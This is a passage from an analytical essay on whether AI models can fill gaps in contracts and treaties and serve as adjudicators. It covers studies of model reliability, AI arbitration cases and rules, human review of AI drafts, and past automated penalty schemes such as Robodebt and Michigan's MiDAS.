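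The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts and wrong on the same five. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been right on only about 53 contracts and would almost certainly never have all been wrong on the same one. Each of the five contracts they all got wrong had a term that reversed normal practice, such as a licence that let its holder transfer the rights to anyone without asking. Kota found the same weakness in panels of models that settled prediction-market questions. Adding models to a panel therefore gives the least protection when the parties agreed on something unusual.

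A treaty on automated air defence would probably be unusual. There are few similar agreements for a model to learn from, and each side would make concessions that suit only this rivalry. So 60 per cent may be a better guide to the model's accuracy than 88 per cent. At 88 per cent, any air-defence bond from about 2.6 to 17 points would work, but no bond would work at 60 per cent, because any such bond requires accuracy of at least two in three.

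### How much the wording of the question matters

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) criticised earlier work by Arbel and Hoffman before the new experiment appeared. One of its examples is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. One OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but its successor favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91 per cent of the time, whichever answer was listed there. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the options in the main experiment to guard against this bias.

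An innocent-looking addition to a question can reverse an AI model's answer. In 2024 the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, which mattered in an insurance case. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, put the question to a small open model, which replied that it could count as landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that it typically would not. They present this as a proof of concept, since they used one small model and a single sample of each answer. But neither version of the question looks biased, so a judge who read the transcript might not notice that the wording had affected the answer.

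Jonathan Choi tested the effect of rewording more systematically and concluded that models are unreliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed the results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that had judged 2,000 rewordings of each of five disputes. The verdict changed in at most 3 per cent of rewordings for two disputes, and in between 28 and 52 per cent for two others. All five disputes came from hard appeals, where people most want a reliable judge. Arbel and Hoffman reply that people disagree at least as much. On questions about the ordinary meaning of words, a typical person in Choi's study differed from the average human answer by 21 to 23 percentage points, and the models differed from it by 20 to 24.

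That comparison is less reassuring for a treaty, because a state could privately test different wordings on the model, just as it could test false documents.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also argued that no experiment could show whether a model's interpretation was correct, because there is no independent record of what a legal text means. The hidden-term experiment answers this objection well for terms the parties wrote, but there is still nothing to check the model against when they never wrote the term.

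### How models decide cases

An adjudicator that fills a gap in an agreement usually also decides who wins. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a model does this by giving GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the original researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

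GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the human judges did the opposite. According to Arbel and Hoffman's summary of the original experiment, changing the defendant's identity, which was legally irrelevant, shifted the rate at which judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while precedent had no detectable effect.

Rival states might well prefer an adjudicator that ignores sympathy. But Posner and Saran argue that judges' willingness to depart from a rule is a strength when following it would lead to a bad outcome. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton highlights another of their findings, that GPT decided almost exactly as law students had. Posner and Saran took this as a sign that GPT was a worse judge than the professionals.

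Models may also depend less than people on clear rules. In a later experiment on a technical question of jurisdiction, a GPT model followed the law equally well whether the law was a rule or a standard. Judges followed the rule somewhat more often than the standard, but the difference could have been chance.

Other standards depend on matters of degree, which models judge less well. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models were better at identifying which factors mattered to people than at estimating how much each one mattered. A model might therefore recognise that an officer "in charge" needs time to think and the power to refuse, but be less reliable about how much time is enough.

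### Naming the model in advance

Arbel and Hoffman want each side in a lawsuit to be able to submit a model's prediction as evidence, disclose how it got the result, and let the other side challenge it. They do not propose replacing judges with models. To stop people from shopping around for a favourable model after a dispute begins, they suggest choice-of-model clauses, which name the model, version and procedure in the contract. The clause should specify the prompt and whether the model can search the internet. If it names several models, it also needs a rule for ties. In the 119-contract test, the six models produced no majority answer on eight contracts.

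The parties also have to decide what happens when a new version of the model comes out. Courts often read a contract's reference to a technical standard as including later revisions. Arbel and Hoffman would treat models the same way, so parties who wanted to keep the original version would have to say so in the contract.

Updating the model suits an ordinary business contract but would be risky in a treaty. The company that releases the next version could change what the treaty requires, deliberately or not, and would probably be subject to the laws of one of the two states. Freezing the model avoids this, but the states would have to keep their own copies because the company might withdraw it. The OpenAI model that favoured the second divorce filing was no longer available when Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the test. A frozen model's information about the weapons it had to rule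 on would also become increasingly outdated, and each state would have years to look for wording that produced the answers it wanted.

Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that naming a model in advance achieves much. If small details of the prompt can change the result, the parties have to agree on those details, and many depend on the particular dispute. Parties who can foresee a dispute clearly enough to agree on the prompt might as well negotiate the answer. A clause could partly avoid this problem by requiring hundreds of rewordings of the prompt and acting only on a verdict that nearly all of them produce. On Arbel and Hoffman's figures, that would settle about half of Choi's disputes and leave the most contested ones without a verdict.

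The clause would probably be most useful before anyone signs. Both sides could run the draft through the chosen model, see how it would fill each gap, and revise the text wherever they disliked the prediction. Arbel and Hoffman expect this to make accidental gaps rarer. A gap might remain because both parties accepted the model's prediction, and enforcing it would then be much like enforcing a written term. But a gap might also remain because one party disliked the prediction and kept quiet to avoid reopening negotiations. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could tell these cases apart using records of the drafting, including what the parties asked the model.

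Rival states would be unlikely to hand over those records. Each state would also have a reason to search privately for gaps that the model would fill in that state's favour, and to leave them in the text. The other state could find the same gaps, but only if it thought to ask the model the same questions. The treaty's requirements where its text is silent might then depend on which state had searched harder.

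### Does software that only recommends targets break the rule?

Suppose the treaty requires a human officer to be in charge of every air-defence decision. It allows software to detect and track aircraft, and it requires logs of everything shown to the officer. Its stated purpose is to prevent a war caused by software error. State A then installs software that ranks aircraft as targets and recommends when to fire. An officer must approve each launch, and in exercises officers have approved all 200 recommendations. State B claims that State A has breached the treaty.

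The rest of the text provides evidence for both sides. The treaty allows software to detect and track, so the negotiators may have meant to exclude anything more. But the requirement for logs suggests they expected officers to rely on what software showed them. The stated purpose favours State B, since an error could start a war just as easily if officers approve everything.

A model might predict that the states would have allowed recommendations as long as the officer had enough time and information to reject them. That prediction fits every clause, but it also resembles existing military policy, such as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so a model might make it whatever these two states had wanted. Even if the prediction is right, the adjudicator still has to decide whether 200 approvals in a row show that the officers could not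 really refuse, or only that the software's recommendations were good.

Whether there is a right answer depends on why the treaty is silent. If the negotiators agreed that recommendations were acceptable and then left the sentence out by mistake, the model is predicting a term they actually agreed on. The hidden-term experiment most closely resembles this situation.

The states may instead have argued about recommendations, failed to agree and signed anyway. In that case they had no shared intention to recover, and a prediction would give one state something it had failed to win in the negotiations. Arbel and Hoffman call such silences true gaps. They think that if a court fills these gaps at all, it should pay little attention to what the parties would have wanted.

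The hardest case is when nobody had thought of such software. Arbel and Hoffman believe that the rest of a contract often still shows what the parties would have agreed, because the same people wrote it with the same priorities. This is plausible for a routine loan, but for the treaty the answer depends on a negotiation that never took place, including how badly State A would have wanted the software and what State B would have demanded in return. The experiment did not test this, because it hid only terms that somebody had written. A model's prediction could come with a confidence of 87 per cent, but there would be no outcome to check it against.

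Unless the negotiators agreed on this point, an adjudicator that rules on the software is adding a new term to the treaty and needs some other basis for doing so. The traditional starting point in international law is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. That principle would favour State A, while the treaty's stated purpose favours State B. Choosing between the principle and the purpose means deciding how much risk of accidental war the two countries should accept, which is a political decision that neither government has made.

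The states could limit the enforcer's power by requiring a state to forfeit its bond only when a written term clearly covers the conduct, or when nearly all models and rewordings produce the same answer about how to fill the gap. All other cases would go back to the two governments without a penalty. The models could still all make the same mistake about an unusual term, and each state would have a reason to design its next weapon to fall into a gap that carries no penalty.

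## When is an AI's ruling on a dispute legitimate?

An AI's ruling on a dispute is legitimate when the losing side has good reason to comply even though it still disagrees. Suppose an AI adjudicator rules that State A broke the air-defence treaty because its officers approved every launch the software recommended. The ruling might be correct, but State A has no duty to accept it unless the adjudicator had authority to decide. In private disputes, this authority comes mainly from the parties' consent. Parties can usually agree to let an AI help, but courts and lawmakers still expect a person to make the final decision.

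### An award annulled for how the arbitrator reached it

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) shows unusually clearly how a ruling's accuracy differs from its authority. Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health service for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Its agreement allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but the notice came nearly three years after the health service first refused to pay. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

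Osman and the association that represents such providers asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that the 90-day limit illegally shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because Quebec courts cannot overturn an arbitrator's award for an error of law, and an appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement. The arbitrator's conclusion could therefore have stood.

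Sheehan annulled the award anyway because the arbitrator had supported it with an article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. No expert testified that the arbitrator had used AI, but Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated authority to it and failed to check the result. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

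The judgment gives several reasons why arbitrators must decide for themselves. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to that person's decision. Arbitrators also have to keep their deliberations secret. And judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. Arbitrators may still use clerks and research assistants, and Sheehan added that minor use of AI might not invalidate an award.

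The invented sources show that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence that an AI made the decision, because the arbitrator could have decided alone and then asked an AI to find support. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. As models invent fewer sources, courts will have less evidence of delegation even if arbitrators delegate more.

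In the United States, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a challenge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California, ended without a ruling on AI. John LaPaglia had sought about $3,300 in damages from Valve, owner of the games platform Steam, for allegedly inflated prices. After an arbitrator ruled for Valve, LaPaglia accused the arbitrator of outsourcing the decision to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, his petition pointed to facts that were not in the record, and to a 29-page award that arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) describes the claim as weak, partly because LaPaglia relied on ChatGPT's assessment that an AI had probably written the award.

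The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding that question, because the petition raised no issue of federal law and an award of zero dollars could not meet the $75,000 threshold for the other route into federal court. Valve told the court that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Neither of those arbitrators had asked the parties' permission to use AI. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, does ask. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents, without witnesses. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA now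 offers it for other commercial cases too, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

Both sides have to opt in. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the party bringing the claim pays $2,500, and the other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses but the contract requires AAA arbitration, the case goes to the ordinary process. If it agrees, the case proceeds as follows:

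1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries.
3. The AI chooses a human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects to that person on grounds such as bias, the association removes them and the AI chooses a replacement.
4. The AI analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
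5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs it.

The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Human arbitrators must be impartial and diligent, and the association tells them in its general guidance to use independent judgment and check AI output against trusted sources. But the rules set no minimum time for the review, and arbitrators do not have to form their own view before reading the draft.

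The association insists on its website that the AI does not decide cases. It is more candid in its rules, under which the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI that the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises.

Few parties seem to have tried the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. For comparison, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the AAA in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers interested but reluctant to be the first to use it.

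The association now reports that in early results, cases finish 20–25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. It doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on. Quinn Emanuel reported nearly identical claims in May, when the latest known number of awards was zero, so the figures may have begun as estimates. In February the association had promised to shorten cases from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent.

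### Where an AI's authority could come from

Consent is the easiest way to justify an AI adjudicator's authority. Two construction companies that choose the AAA's tool know roughly what they are getting. Consent means less when one side writes the contract and the other clicks to accept it. LaPaglia went to arbitration because Steam's subscriber agreement required it, and the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

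The parties also need to know which AI they are consenting to. The AAA's rules specify which edition of the rules applies to a case, but not which version of the software, which has already reached release 1.6. A choice-of-model clause would specify the version.

A ruling also gains authority when the losing side can read the reasons and contest them. Even if a model's written reasons do not show how it reached its answer, people can check whether the argument is sound. In the Quebec case, anyone could look up the five sources and find that they did not exist. But the parties need a chance to check and contest the reasons before a penalty takes effect. In the AAA's process, they can correct the AI's summaries but never see its analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

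An AI adjudicator is in some ways more impartial than a human one. It has no business partners or career to protect, and in Posner and Saran's experiment GPT-4o's decisions didn't depend on how sympathetic the defendant seemed. But a system trained on past awards would probably reproduce any bias in them, such as a tendency to favor contractors over property owners. Human arbitrators are biased in different directions, so their biases partly cancel out across many cases, while a single system could apply the same bias to every case. A party in an AAA case can have the human arbitrator replaced, but it can't remove the AI once the case has begun unless the other side agrees or the association decides that the case is unsuitable.

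Appeals could correct an AI's mistakes, but arbitration rarely allows them, whether the arbitrator is a human or an AI. Even a legally dubious award usually stands in Quebec, and an AAA arbitrator who has signed an award can correct only minor errors, such as typos or miscalculations. Businesses accept this to get a quick, final decision. Two states with a large bond at stake might not, especially if a mistaken penalty could start a crisis. They would also need to appeal to a different kind of judge, not just another model, because different models often make the same mistakes.

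AI adjudicators are weakest on accountability to the people they judge. A human arbitrator who decides carelessly can lose future appointments, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) can remove one for bias or lack of diligence. An AI has no reputation or income to lose. The organisation that runs it could be held responsible for its mistakes instead, but the AAA's rules exclude liability for both the association and its human arbitrators.

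In the air-defence treaty, the two governments could keep the power to dismiss the adjudicator's operators. If either government could dismiss them alone, it might do so just before a ruling went against it. If both had to agree, a government that benefited from a biased adjudicator could block the dismissal. The governments might do better to appoint the operators for fixed terms, so that each could refuse to reappoint them when a term ended but could not remove them during a case.

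### What the law requires

Courts enforce most foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, which does not mention AI. It lets a court refuse enforcement if the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the Quebec provision closely mirrors this ground, so courts elsewhere may find the judgment useful. Most courts also require the defect to be serious or to have affected the outcome. A court may therefore refuse to enforce an award if the arbitrator secretly let an AI decide, but parties who agreed to an AI draft would have much less reason to object.

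It is less clear whether courts would enforce an award that no human had reviewed. Law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforcing one under the Federal Arbitration Act would be questionable, even though the Act generally holds parties to their agreements. The Act also makes awards hard to overturn, and David Horton, another law professor, doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn one. An American court might therefore have upheld an award like the one in Quebec.

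California has moved towards a stricter rule. Under its bill SB 574, as quoted by ComplexDiscovery, arbitrators "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that this rule was still in the bill as it neared enactment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of AI laws on 30 September 2026. The package apparently included SB 574, since *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes a ban on lawyers handing core legal work to AI that matches another part of the bill.

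Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* had warned that SB 574 would make the AAA's AI arbitrator virtually unusable. That depends on whether the AI's draft counts as part of the arbitrator's decision-making, and the AAA's phrase "preliminary decision" would make it harder to argue that it doesn't. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration.

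The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in arbitration and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, and this exemption might cover an adjudicator built for the air-defence treaty.

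India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations on AI in courts in June 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that the regulations would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker solely accountable. They would not apply directly to arbitration. In July the same court criticised two company-law tribunals for treating material invented by AI as precedent, and held that AI may only assist a human judge.

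Two states could still agree to let an AI interpret their treaty, because states can choose how to settle their disputes. But giving the AI the final word would go further than most courts and lawmakers have been willing to go.

### Do people find AI rulings fair?

Lawyers are more comfortable with AI doing calculations than summarising arguments. In a 2025 survey of the arbitration field by the law firm White & Case, 77 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest, and 66 per cent with using it to summarise the parties' submissions, though neither task involves deciding who wins.

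The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The association reads this as a sign that experience builds trust, but people who already trust AI may also be more likely to use it. The association sells an AI arbitrator, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation.

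Professionals who use AI may judge it differently from people who lose a case to it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments on the views of ordinary people, who generally rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap narrowed when the parties got a hearing, which the AAA's tool does not offer, and when the AI's decision was easier to understand. In some versions, people rated the AI court as no less fair. Much of the remaining advantage of human judges came from the belief that they would be more accurate and thorough, so opinions could change as AI systems improve.

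Sheehan worried that people would lose confidence in the courts if they believed an opaque machine had decided a case. The experiments partly support this worry. Even the participants who seem to accept an AI judge have nothing at stake, and a government that has just forfeited a large bond might be much less willing to accept the ruling.

### When the reviewer nearly always agrees

Most of these laws and procedures rely on a human to review the AI's work. *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, acknowledges that cynics expect human arbitrators to rubber-stamp the AI's drafts. Its author prefers to believe that they will be especially careful because they are taking part in an important experiment. That may be true of the first few cases, but it is less likely once the tool becomes routine. The fixed fee also covers both the association's costs and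 the arbitrator's pay, so an arbitrator who rewrites a draft probably does much more work for little or no extra money.

Travers Smith, a law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether human reviewers had confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. Publishing the share of decisions overturned would help, but it would not reveal whether the reviewers had been careful. If reviewers change only drafts that contain a serious error, a low share could mean that the AI made few such errors or that the reviewers missed them.

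| Drafts with a serious error | Share of errors reviewers catch | How often reviewers agree with the AI | Bad awards that reviewers sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 96% | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | 45 |
| 10 | 80% | 99.2% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 9 |

An agreement rate above 99 per cent could come from careless reviewers of a mediocre system or careful reviewers of a good one. Careless review of the better AI produces slightly fewer bad awards than careful review of the weaker one, so a party that cares only about accuracy might not mind the carelessness. But if the parties agreed to a decision by a person, careless review would not give them one.

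A better test would be for the AAA to occasionally give its arbitrators a draft with a deliberate mistake, in a practice case that affects nobody, and count how many notice. In other cases, it could ask arbitrators to write down their own decision before they see the AI's. Deciding first would also restore some of what Sheehan valued about writing reasons, because a reviewer who reads a fluent draft never has to work out whether the argument is sound.

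The same test could help settle the dispute over State A's officers, who approved all 200 recommendations in exercises. If 20 of those recommendations had been deliberately wrong, State B would have strong evidence that the officers were not in charge. If the officers had instead rejected nearly all 20 and approved the rest, State A could show that their usual agreement was not a sign of carelessness. The treaty could also require such tests for the people who review the AI adjudicator. These reviewers would also need enough time, which reduces the advantage of a fast adjudicator.

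### People who never agreed

The more people a ruling affects without their consent, the weaker consent becomes as a basis for its authority. The AAA avoids part of this problem by limiting its tool to disputes between two parties. Osman was bound by the 90-day limit without having negotiated it, because its association had agreed to the limit on its behalf and Quebec law made the agreement binding on the association's members. People often accept being represented this way, especially when they can vote for or replace their representatives.

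Governments consent for their citizens in a similar way, although many citizens cannot vote their government out. A treaty also affects people whom neither government represents. If an adjudicator ruled that State A had to slow down its air defence, an ally that relied on State A for protection would be less safe. Treaties do not normally bind other states without their consent, but the ally would bear the risk anyway. The two states could let the ally submit evidence and arguments, but it would still have no control over the outcome.

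People born after a government signs an agreement cannot consent to its signing. Ordinary treaties bind later governments too, but those governments can usually try to renegotiate, withdraw under the treaty's terms, or refuse to comply and accept the consequences. Each generation that keeps a treaty it could have left gives it some new support. An automatic enforcer that took away those choices would still be acting on the consent of the government that signed, perhaps decades after its leaders had died.

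## What has happened when penalties were made automatic?

Governments have made penalties automatic before, mostly without AI. Australia and Michigan used computers to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to, and both took money from many people who owed nothing. The United States and the European Union set automatic penalties for their own budgets, then softened or cancelled many of them. United Nations sanctions on Iran returned automatically in 2025, but Russia and China refused to apply them. On this evidence, automatic penalties are much harder to escape for people who cannot change the rules than for governments that can, although there are exceptions.

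### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find and recover overpaid benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a 2021 judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, explains that benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread those earnings evenly over each period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

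Averaging a year's income over its 26 fortnights gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the claimant, who correctly reported no income while on benefits, appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The government demanded money when a person did not explain a mismatch. Claimants had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with evidence from jobs they had left years earlier. If they failed, the government took money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. It unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

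Ministers could have stopped the Robodebt scheme at any time. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a later Federal Court of Australia judgment, quotes a public inquiry's account of how the scheme began. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that income averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Officials then prepared a cabinet proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Once the scheme was running, tribunals repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging, but the government kept using the method on other people.

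The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019 and cancelled the affected debts in 2020. In 2021 a judge approved a first class-action settlement of A$112 million, and thought there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then published thousands of documents, which former claimants used to argue that officials had known or not cared.

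In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal in June 2026. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

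The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them, and a body to audit such systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

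### Michigan's fraud detector

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. In many cases, without human involvement, the system determined that a claimant had committed fraud and imposed a penalty.

Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different groups of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's figure, which covers appeals. People with a good defence are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure may overstate the general error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports the often-quoted 93 per cent, which comes from a partial review. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)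 gives the fullest count, covering every case the claimant had not appealed.

| Cases | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|
| Appeals, according to the state auditor | 92% |
| Some of the cases, in the 2016 state review | 93% |
| All 40,195 unappealed cases decided by computer alone | 85% |
| All 22,589 unappealed cases that an investigator also handled | 44% |

Across the last two groups, the state withdrew about 44,000 of 62,784 findings. These percentages are the share of accusations that were wrong. The false-alarm rate, which limits the size of a treaty bond, is instead the share of honest people who are accused. Calculating it also requires knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS did not flag.

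The agency maintains that in most of the overturned cases people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The state had therefore often detected an overpayment correctly and then punished it as fraud. An AI adjudicator could make the same mistake under a treaty that sets different penalties for accidental and deliberate breaches.

Investigators seem to have helped, but the comparison is imperfect because cases were not assigned to them at random. They also applied a faulty rule, because Michigan, like Robodebt, had averaged wages, in its case across a three-month quarter. This practice lay behind 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch of cases that staff had handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A human reviewer who applies the same faulty rule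 as the computer will repeat many of its errors.

Claimants could appeal, but appealing did not always stop the penalty. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong. Teddy Broe missed his deadline because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used after his benefits ended.

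The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015, but compensation took far longer. Bauserman sued that September. An appeal court ruled in 2017 that the claims were too late. The state's supreme court partly reversed that ruling in 2019, but its decision still reduced the number of people who could be paid (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In 2022 the supreme court confirmed that victims could seek damages. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than ten years after MiDAS began accusing people. About 3,000 people share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

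### Automatic cuts to the US budget

The US Congress tried to bind itself in the Budget Control Act of 2011. The Act set yearly limits on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress approves each year. It also set up a special committee of Congress to find savings. If Congress did not pass at least $1.2 trillion in savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The cuts would fall on defence and other programmes, so that Republicans and Democrats would each have something to lose.

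The threat of automatic cuts did not produce a deal. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion, but they then took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) shows that Congress raised the spending limits again in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The table gives the combined defence and non-defence limits in billions of dollars.

| Budget year | Limit set in 2011 | Limit after the automatic reduction | Limit after Congress changed it |
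|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,047 | 950 | 1,002 |
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,299 |

From 2013 to 2021, the automatic reductions came to about $822 billion, and Congress added back about $808 billion. But up to 2017 Congress restored only about two-fifths of the reductions, so the penalty did restrain spending for several years. From 2018 the limits were higher than the ones Congress had originally set. Congress could also avoid the limits without changing them, by labelling spending as an emergency or as part of an overseas war.

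Relaxing the limits required a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The penalty was therefore harder to remove than if a simple majority had been enough, but each party wanted more spending on something, so they could trade support for each other's increases.

Congress treated the Act's automatic cuts to mandatory spending, which continues each year without a new vote, very differently. These cuts were due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, often in the same laws that raised the other limits, so that savings in later years would help pay for spending now. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* reports that they now run until 2032, and into 2033 for Medicare, the health programme for older people. Its *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* puts the 2027 cuts at $38.2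 billion, including $27.4 billion from Medicare and certain other health programmes. The Medicare cuts reduce payments to hospitals and doctors, who can lobby Congress but do not decide whether the cuts continue.

A related law has never produced a cut. Since 2010 the government has had to keep a running total of how much new tax and mandatory-spending laws add to the deficit. If the total is above zero at the end of a session of Congress, the president must order automatic cuts. The mechanism has worked as written, but Congress controls the total that triggers the cuts and has prevented them by leaving laws out of it or resetting it to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws with full or partial exclusions and five that wiped existing balances. A law passed in 2025 erased balances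 of $2.6 trillion on the five-year version of the total and $4.4 trillion on the ten-year version.

### The EU's deficit fines

In the EU, the governments that might be fined for running large deficits also helped to decide on the fines. EU rules require member states to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and a euro country that breaks this limit and ignores instructions to correct it can be fined. In November 2003, when France and Germany were both in breach, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The EU's top court annulled the suspension in 2004 but held that ministers did not have to adopt the next step towards sanctions. Governments loosened the rules in 2005.

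After the debt crisis, the EU tried to make fines nearly automatic. Under a 2011 reform, a fine proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. The usual fine was 0.2 per cent of a country's GDP, which for Spain would have been about €2 billion.

The reform's first real test came in July 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The Commission could reduce or cancel a fine if a government gave good reasons, and it proposed a fine of zero for both countries. Ministers accepted this in August. The reform had made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still decide not to ask for one. Earlier that year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said "because it is France" when explaining the leniency shown to France over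 its large deficit.

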